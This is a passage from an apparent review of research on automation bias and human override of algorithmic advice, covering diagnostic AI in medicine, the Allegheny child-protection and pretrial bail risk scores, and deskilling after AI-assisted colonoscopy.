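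The participants' mistake is easier to excuse in the first experiment than in the second. They treated more of the patients with the high label, so more of those patients recovered, about 65% against 48% on these averages. The AI would have seemed right to a physician who kept only a rough count of recoveries by label, even though the physician's own choices had produced the difference. Participants could discover this only by comparing treated patients across labels. In the second experiment, recovery did not depend on the label or the drug, and participants still thought the drug worked.

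The researchers had expected people who trusted AI to follow the labels more. They measured this in the first experiment, and neither a good opinion of AI in general nor a belief that this AI was reliable made a detectable difference.

The setting was artificial, in that participants had no patient histories, test results or colleagues, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues concede that, with an unknown disease, it may have been sensible to defer to the only guidance available, but this does little to justify the ratings participants gave after seeing 60 results. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human source. An earlier version with lay participants, which did not present the labels as the work of an AI, produced the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes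 another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they were told it came from an AI or from a human expert. The weakness may lie in how people take advice from any source.

### Wrong advice about real diseases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

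In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some recommendations with deliberate errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76% in the second. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, each wrong one lowered the score on its case by about 28 points. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of physicians did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

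Two experiments with medical images show how well experience protects physicians against wrong AI advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall.

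| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. The most experienced aneurysm readers were not swayed at all, though each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. The most experienced mammogram readers still got fewer than half the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

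Sánchez warns against applying the mammogram figures to routine screening, because a real system would be wrong far less often than in 12 cases out of 40. That makes the total harm smaller, but complacency may well lead radiologists to catch a smaller share of the errors.

An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had filled the test set with errors. But unlike the Pakistani trial, it compared how readers performed with faulty AI and on their own.

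Physicians can also judge a case correctly and still act on wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which trainees sometimes chose the correct BI-RADS category when shown a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate.

### Why wrong advice gets through

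One likely mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust too little. The results of the experiments by Vinas and colleagues fit anchoring but don't prove it, because no physician made a decision before seeing the label.

An answer on the screen also changes what people look for. Participants in the first of those experiments left only about three of the 30 patients with the high label untreated, so they had little chance of discovering how such patients did without the drug. In the eye-tracking study, the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that a wrong prompt drew them to the wrong place or cut their search short.

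Deferring to a system that is usually right is reasonable on average. A physician who always defers to a system that is right for 95 patients in 100 will also be right for those 95, which may be better than the physician can do alone, but will be wrong about the other five. Dratsch's ten correct suggestions briefly imitated the experience of working with such a reliable system.

There is less direct evidence about time pressure. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. He finds all three conditions in the examination of bone marrow for blood cancer, but he reasons from how pathologists work and did not run an experiment. The physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case and still let errors through, so time pressure can't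 be the whole explanation.

### Which remedies work

If anchoring is the problem, physicians could record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The trial gives modest support for answering first. Overall performance is also a poor measure of the benefit, which should appear mainly in cases where the AI is wrong.

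Recording the physician's diagnosis before the AI gives its advice also lets the hospital count how often the AI corrected the physician and how often it led the physician to abandon a correct diagnosis. The recorded diagnosis should probably be kept out of the AI's input, because an AI that has already read it is no longer giving an independent opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that what clinicians tell a system can make its advice better or worse.

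Explanations have a poor record of protecting physicians from wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the harm. In another experiment, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports similar concerns from a study of primary care physicians and lay people in *Nature Medicine*. Part of the problem is that many explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction. Sánchez points out that they can make a system more convincing without helping anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

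Confidence scores are more promising. Dratsch recommended showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society. The scores have to be calibrated, meaning that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Gitau gives the example of a bone marrow cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell, the type that matters in diagnosing myeloma. If the screen shows only "plasma cell", the pathologist can't tell that the model gave nearly even odds. Gitau would also let models withhold an answer and send such cases to an expert.

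*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

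This is the best result here for any change to the interface, but the researchers produced the rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families, not from ChatGPT's own confidence. The physicians were in effect getting a second opinion, and the models may detect errors planted by a researcher more easily than errors they would have made themselves. The trial also does not separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure.

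It is also the closest test of an interface that makes physicians pause. A red light encourages them to look again but doesn't require it. Gitau wants disagreeing with an AI recommendation to be easy, and wants physicians to confirm each recommendation explicitly before it enters the medical record. They could easily start clicking through that confirmation without thinking.

There is much less evidence for training with planted errors. In a pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did an exercise with a chatbot. The Pakistani trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. A fair test would train some physicians on cases with hidden errors and others on cases without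 them, then compare how many new errors each group caught and how much good advice each rejected. The test should measure both because a course could help physicians catch more errors merely by making them suspicious of everything.

### A second reader: the Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening already had a second reader before AI arrived. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways to add AI: it can replace one of the two, sort the mammograms by risk, or assist a radiologist who is reading them. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial combined the second and third:

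1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists used the AI's output as decision support, and the decision to recall a woman remained theirs.

The AI could therefore take away the second reader, but never the first. The trial randomised nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Its latest analysis adds interval cancers, which come to light between one screening round and the next and include those that the readers missed. Sánchez gives the results:

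| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screen-reading work fell by 44%, which implies that only about one examination in nine had a second reader. The radiologists found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, but the trial was designed only to show that the rate was not materially worse. None of the three published analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, the finding of cancers that would never have caused harm. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the extra detections are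 mostly a real benefit, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

Radiologists did badly in Dratsch's experiment but well in MASAI. One reason is that the AI's errors are much rarer in screening. Another is that a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, whereas Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. MASAI's workflow also assigns a second reader to the exams most likely to show cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian cohort study, found that the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening.

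The other 13% are a concern because, under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read those women's mammograms, with a reassuring score from the AI, much as with the cancers missed in the eye-tracking study. MASAI's totals show that the gains outweighed any such losses, but they don't show how large the losses were or how often a radiologist correctly overrode the AI.

Hiding the AI's result until the radiologists have finished avoids this problem. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than conventional reading. It protects the radiologists' independent judgement but doesn't save them any time. *Ten Years of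 Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that a radiologist paired with the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, and so did the AI alone.

### When the machine is much better than the physician

Radiologists and AI seem about equally good at finding breast cancer. Override is much harder to defend where AI is far more accurate than physicians, and a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 suggests that this is the case for difficult diagnoses. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts, asking questions and ordering tests step by step before making a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency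 cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

Suppose the physicians' mistakes and the system's were unrelated. Then in 53% of the hard cases only the system would be right, and in 6% only the physician. When only one of them was right, it would be the system nine times out of ten, so most overrides would be false overrides. A physician who always insisted on their own diagnosis would cut accuracy from 83% to 36%, while one who always knew which of the two to believe would raise it only to 89%.

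An essay published in JAMA in August argues, according to Medical Economics, that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, so physicians who oversee it might make care worse. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though they did not test this. Physicians can therefore err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and telling them to trust AI more or less would only exchange one error for the other.

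For hard diagnostic cases, I see no good answer to this objection if overriding the system means a generalist replaces its diagnosis with an unaided guess.

A physician can reject a diagnosis without having a better one, by ordering a test that would tell two diseases apart or by calling a specialist. If the rejected diagnosis was right, the result is an extra test and some delay. In Microsoft's study, the physicians and the system worked separately, so no physician saw the system's answer and decided whether to accept it. The study therefore measures the system's error rate, but not how many of its errors physicians would catch or how many of its right answers they would wrongly override.

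The cases also differ from those in a clinic. Journals publish cases like these because they are unusual and instructive, and each has a diagnosis to find. Many real patients have something common, or nothing that needs treatment, and a system that excels at rare diseases could still recommend needless tests for them. The relevant facts in a simulation are already in the file and available on request, while a physician in a clinic has to get them from a patient who may be confused, frightened or leaving something out. One of the best reasons to override a system is knowing something it was never told, and a simulated case gives physicians little opportunity to override it for that reason.

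The comparison with physicians depends on the tools they had. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that 21 generalists working without search engines, textbooks or colleagues scored 19.9% in a 2025 version of the test. Access to reference materials may explain much of the rise to 36%. Hospitals would normally bring in specialists for cases this hard, and a specialist's override might be right far more often than a generalist's.

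A system's error rate can also be much higher in use than its buyers think. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Clinicians who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have discovered these error rates, which became clear only when someone reviewed thousands of cases.

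Microsoft's evaluation did not establish how the system affects patient outcomes, and the company plans a hospital study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). That study could measure override directly if physicians recorded a diagnosis before and after seeing the system's, and researchers later compared both with the patient's actual condition.

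## Risk scores in child protection and bail: whether overrides improve decisions

Hospitals can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but officials who detain a defendant or decline to investigate a family often can't check their decision, because the decision itself changes or hides what happens next. Many of these officials in the United States now see a risk score, which software computes from a person's records to estimate the likelihood of a bad outcome. They may override the score, and researchers have examined thousands of cases in which they did. Child-protection staff in one Pennsylvania county followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most bail judges who overrode the score did worse than if they had followed it.

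### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone phones the county's hotline to report that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. The law requires one for reports of physical or sexual abuse. The tool is meant for the other reports, which the county may investigate or dismiss. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

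The first version, which the county replaced in December 2018, worked as follows:

1. Two statistical models estimated, for each child in the report, the chance of removal from home and the chance of another call to the hotline. They drew on the family's records of welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services.
2. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with a twentieth of cases at each step.
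3. The screener saw the highest score for any child, without an explanation. The call itself and the underlying records remained available.
4. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the screener could still dismiss it with a supervisor's approval.

The design therefore made high scores harder to override than low ones, because screeners had to persuade a supervisor before dismissing a high-scoring report but not before investigating a low-scoring family.

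### Wrong scores on the screen

Some time after the launch, the county learned that a fault had corrupted some of the scores. Database queries had returned zeros in place of the recorded values, so the models lacked parts of some families' histories. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff could tell when the tool was wrong. They calculated the correct score for each report and compared it with the score the screener saw. If screeners had relied only on the displayed score, two reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct scores were. The analysis covered 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017.

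| Reports compared | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| Labelled mandatory, all reports | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |

The staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low. When a family's correct removal score was 18 or more, they investigated at about the same rate even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations also tended to support their decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

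Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They resisted these scores noticeably only at the top of the scale, and they still investigated 57% of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. The need for a supervisor's approval and the fear of dismissing a report about a child who is later hurt may each have contributed.

The screeners may also have corrected mistakes without recognising them, by reading the records that the fault had hidden from the models and acting on those. This is enough to protect the family concerned, but it doesn't alert anyone to the fault in the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although this might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

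The screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. For reports whose correct removal score was 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigations that led to no services and did not involve a family with an open case fell from 63% to 56%. These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, so something other than the tool may have contributed.

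All of these screeners had learned to assess reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators. The tool has been in use for ten years, and many of the county's current screeners have probably never worked without it.

### The selective-labels problem

De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the screeners' decisions with the correct score, but not with what would have happened to each child. The county records an investigation's findings only if there is an investigation. The gap in the data is larger for bail judges. If a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether that person misses a court date or is arrested again before trial, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. Nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have done either. Statisticians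 call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome.

Suppose that a score recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 80 of them and overrides the score by detaining the other 20. Of the 80, 12 commit misconduct. Here are two judges who could have produced that record:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants who commit misconduct | 12 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
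| Detained defendants who would have done so | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 70% | 10% |
| Misconduct if the judge had followed the score | 26 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

Judge A's overrides prevent a good deal of misconduct, while Judge B mostly jails people who would have behaved well. But the court's files contain only the first row, which is the same for both judges. Overrides in the other direction leave evidence. If a judge releases someone whom the score recommended detaining, and that person commits a crime, the mistake is on record and may be reported in the newspaper, so a judge could avoid all visible errors by detaining everybody.

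Researchers can get around the problem if part of the process is random, such as which judge hears a case. If a third judge were randomly assigned a similar group of 100 defendants and released them all, researchers could tell from the number who committed misconduct whether the first judge resembled A or B.

Researchers can also randomize whether the judge sees the score. Suppose there are two groups of 100 similar defendants, and judges see the score for only one group. Each group contains about the same number of people who would commit misconduct if released, though nobody knows that number. If 12 released defendants commit misconduct in the group without the score and 9 in the group with it, the judges who saw the score must have detained about three more people who would have committed misconduct. If the number of released defendants who behave well also falls, from 68 to 66, those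 judges detained about two more people needlessly. Showing the score therefore prevented about three errors and caused about two, and researchers can calculate this without knowing how many errors the judges made in total.

### Sixty-two judges and an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used the random assignment of judges to study 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own scoring tool, based on defendants' ages, charges and criminal records. The tool recommended detention for the 16% of cases with the highest score for new crime. Judges released 54% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

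A judge may override a score just because she is more lenient than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, so their outcomes were missing. The judges worked in rotation, so defendants arrested at the same time were assigned a judge more or less by chance. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. The result, 14.7%, estimates the share of defendants who would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. They then repeated the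 calculation for defendants at or below each score to get the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points). On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain (standard error 14 points). Angelova and colleagues report the 90% figure again in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

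The averages support the claim about random release. Among the 83% of defendants who were released, 15.9% committed misconduct, more than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants if everyone had been released. On these figures, the people in jail must have been safer than average, and only about 9% of them, give or take several points, would have committed misconduct if released.

The whole result depends on extending the trend correctly. The method has some support because many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the trend has to be extended only a short distance. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results when they extended it in several other ways. Without the random assignment, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

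### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not distinguish them either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in this group.

The better judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They were more likely to require money bail, whereas the better judges more often set conditions such as treatment or counselling.

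The weaker judges also overreacted when a defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. They then became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

These differences are only suggestive, because judges' attention to mental health was not randomly assigned. They still show the drawback of a single rule for all judges. Forbidding overrides would improve most judges' decisions but lose the knowledge of the few who do better than the score. A court could try to restrict only the weaker judges, and performance was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of the period after allowing for noise. But the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to say reliably who belongs in which group.

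### One score in two states

The Public Safety Assessment is a more widely used pretrial score. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history and current charge to rate their risk of missing court and their risk of being arrested again. It also flags a raised risk of violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the ratings into a recommendation. Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and elsewhere ran randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah in which judges saw the assessment for only some defendants.

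The Wisconsin trial, in Dane County, ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. An early analysis in 2020 found little overall effect on decisions. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found modest shifts towards the recommendations. For instance, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when the court had the assessment, compared with 58% when it didn't. But 28% of defendants in the group with the assessment had a new arrest or citation, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change measurably either.

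Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that bail could deter only about 5% of defendants, while the rest would behave the same either way. If that is right, following or overriding the score could not have changed much.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the same trial to see whether the judges had classified defendants correctly. The assessment did not measurably reduce the judges' errors or make them better at overriding it in the right cases. Always following its recommendation would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues present this analysis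 of interim data as an illustration of their method. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

The newest results come from *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there made their first decision in each case from paper files, without a hearing. They were far harsher than the recommendations, whereas the Wisconsin judges had been more lenient.

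| Share of all cases | Wisconsin, score hidden | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, against a recommendation to release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release, against a recommendation for bail or detention | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All departures from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

Utah judges demanded cash bail about 72% of the time even when they saw a recommendation to release the defendant without bail. Whether they were wrong depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types: those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would stay out of trouble only with it, those who would offend either way, and those who would offend only if cash bail were imposed. An ordinary risk score estimates only what happens after release, so it can't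 separate a person whom bail would stop from one whom it wouldn't. Demanding bail from someone it wouldn't stop costs that person money and may put them in jail without preventing an offense.

Imai and colleagues therefore evaluated the judges' decisions under many assumptions about how harmful cash bail, crime and needless detention are. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often the judges did better with the score than without it, mainly because the score made them more lenient. Under other assumptions the comparison was unclear. Nobody can judge from the trial whether overriding the score was good or bad without first deciding how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime.

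### Racial disparity under override

Overrides can narrow racial gaps or widen them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after Allegheny County introduced its tool, investigations of Black children fell slightly while those of white children rose slightly. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the same tool would have made racially biased decisions on its own, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones.

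*Better Together?* (2025), a more recent field experiment, reports that giving child-protection workers a risk score reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. The score may have given workers a benchmark to use in place of a stereotype. This result is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that workers improved the algorithm's decisions. Their study compared workers who had a score with the score alone, while the experiment compared them with workers who had no score. A worker and a score together may be fairer than either alone.

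Bail judges have a more troubling record. Albright (2023) found that in Kentucky, recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Both groups received the same recommendation, but judges varied in how far they followed it. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm did at the same release rate, among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so a court there would not have had to choose between accuracy and fairness.

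### Why the findings differ

Much of the contrast between the screeners and the judges comes from the kind of error they had to catch. In Allegheny the data were wrong, and a screener could see the right data in another window, so she could correct the score without having to predict a child's future better than a working model could. The judges were using a model that worked as intended. It erred on people who seemed risky on paper and behaved well, or the reverse, and much of that can't be known in advance. The Allegheny study is good evidence that people can catch errors caused by wrong data, but it provides little evidence about whether they could outperform the same system when its data are right.

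Whether an override improves a decision also depends on information that only the person has. The screeners had details from a phone call that the tool never received. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a printed report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they asked the defendant no questions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, separates useful facts that a judge has but the score leaves out from noise such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. Extra information improves an override only if the person can tell the useful facts from the noise.

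Judges have few opportunities to learn which scores are wrong, because they can get immediate and public feedback about a wrongful release but none about a needless detention. Outside pressure doesn't seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright estimated in a 2025 version of the Kentucky study that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. One likely reason is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame if something goes wrong. They may therefore override less without getting better at recognizing wrong scores.

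The studies also measured performance differently, which partly explains why the algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but did worse than the judges in Wisconsin. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well each side ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin recommendations as they stood, including the county's choice of threshold. Those recommendations called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges working without them set it in about 25%. Even when a score ranks people reasonably well, a threshold that is too strict can produce bad recommendations, and many lenient overrides will then be right.

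The scores also differ in quality. A common measure is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who commits misconduct above one who doesn't, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 64% to 73%. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports the Public Safety Assessment, reports 61% for that tool's predictions of new arrests. Such scores leave many errors for a judge to correct, but as the override arithmetic shows, overrides help only if the judge can find those errors without also changing too many correct predictions.

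### The tools in 2026

Both tools remain in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as a current support for call screeners and supervisors. Imai and colleagues report that dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overriding them helps.

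Clark-Bernhardt (2019) told interested parties in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that Dane County would provide the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, without waiting for the results of its own trial. The trial's final report, which found no measurable benefit, came four years later. In February 2026 the county won a place in a national programme that will help it review its pretrial system over 12 months, WisPolitics reported in *Dane County* (2026). The review will have newer data, but since 2020 there has been no random group of defendants whose judges did not see the score.

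## Colonoscopy: detection without AI after routine use of AI

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether call screeners who had always worked with a risk score would still catch its mistakes, but could not test this. The effect of routine AI use on a professional's own ability is easier to study in colonoscopy, because clinics already count what each doctor finds. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported that 19 experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI after that. Researchers in Norway and Japan have since looked for a similar decline and not found one.

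### What the doctor and the AI look for

An endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining for polyps. Some of these small growths are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, so removing them helps prevent it. The AI analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Doctors can easily override it when it marks a harmless fold. Noticing a polyp the AI has missed is much harder, because the doctor has to find it unaided, just as they would without AI.

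The usual measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is crude, because one tiny adenoma counts as much as five large ones. But patients whose doctors have a higher rate are less likely to develop colorectal cancer after the examination, or to die of it.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. The benefit is less clear in everyday practice. When Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, the detection rate was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, and the unit did not keep the system.

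### The Polish study

The four Polish clinics were taking part in a larger trial of AI in colonoscopy. Each introduced the AI in late November or December 2021, and after that the examination date determined whether it was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, when doctors were getting used to the system. Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

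| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. If the patients in the two periods were alike, about 60 in every 1,000 had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

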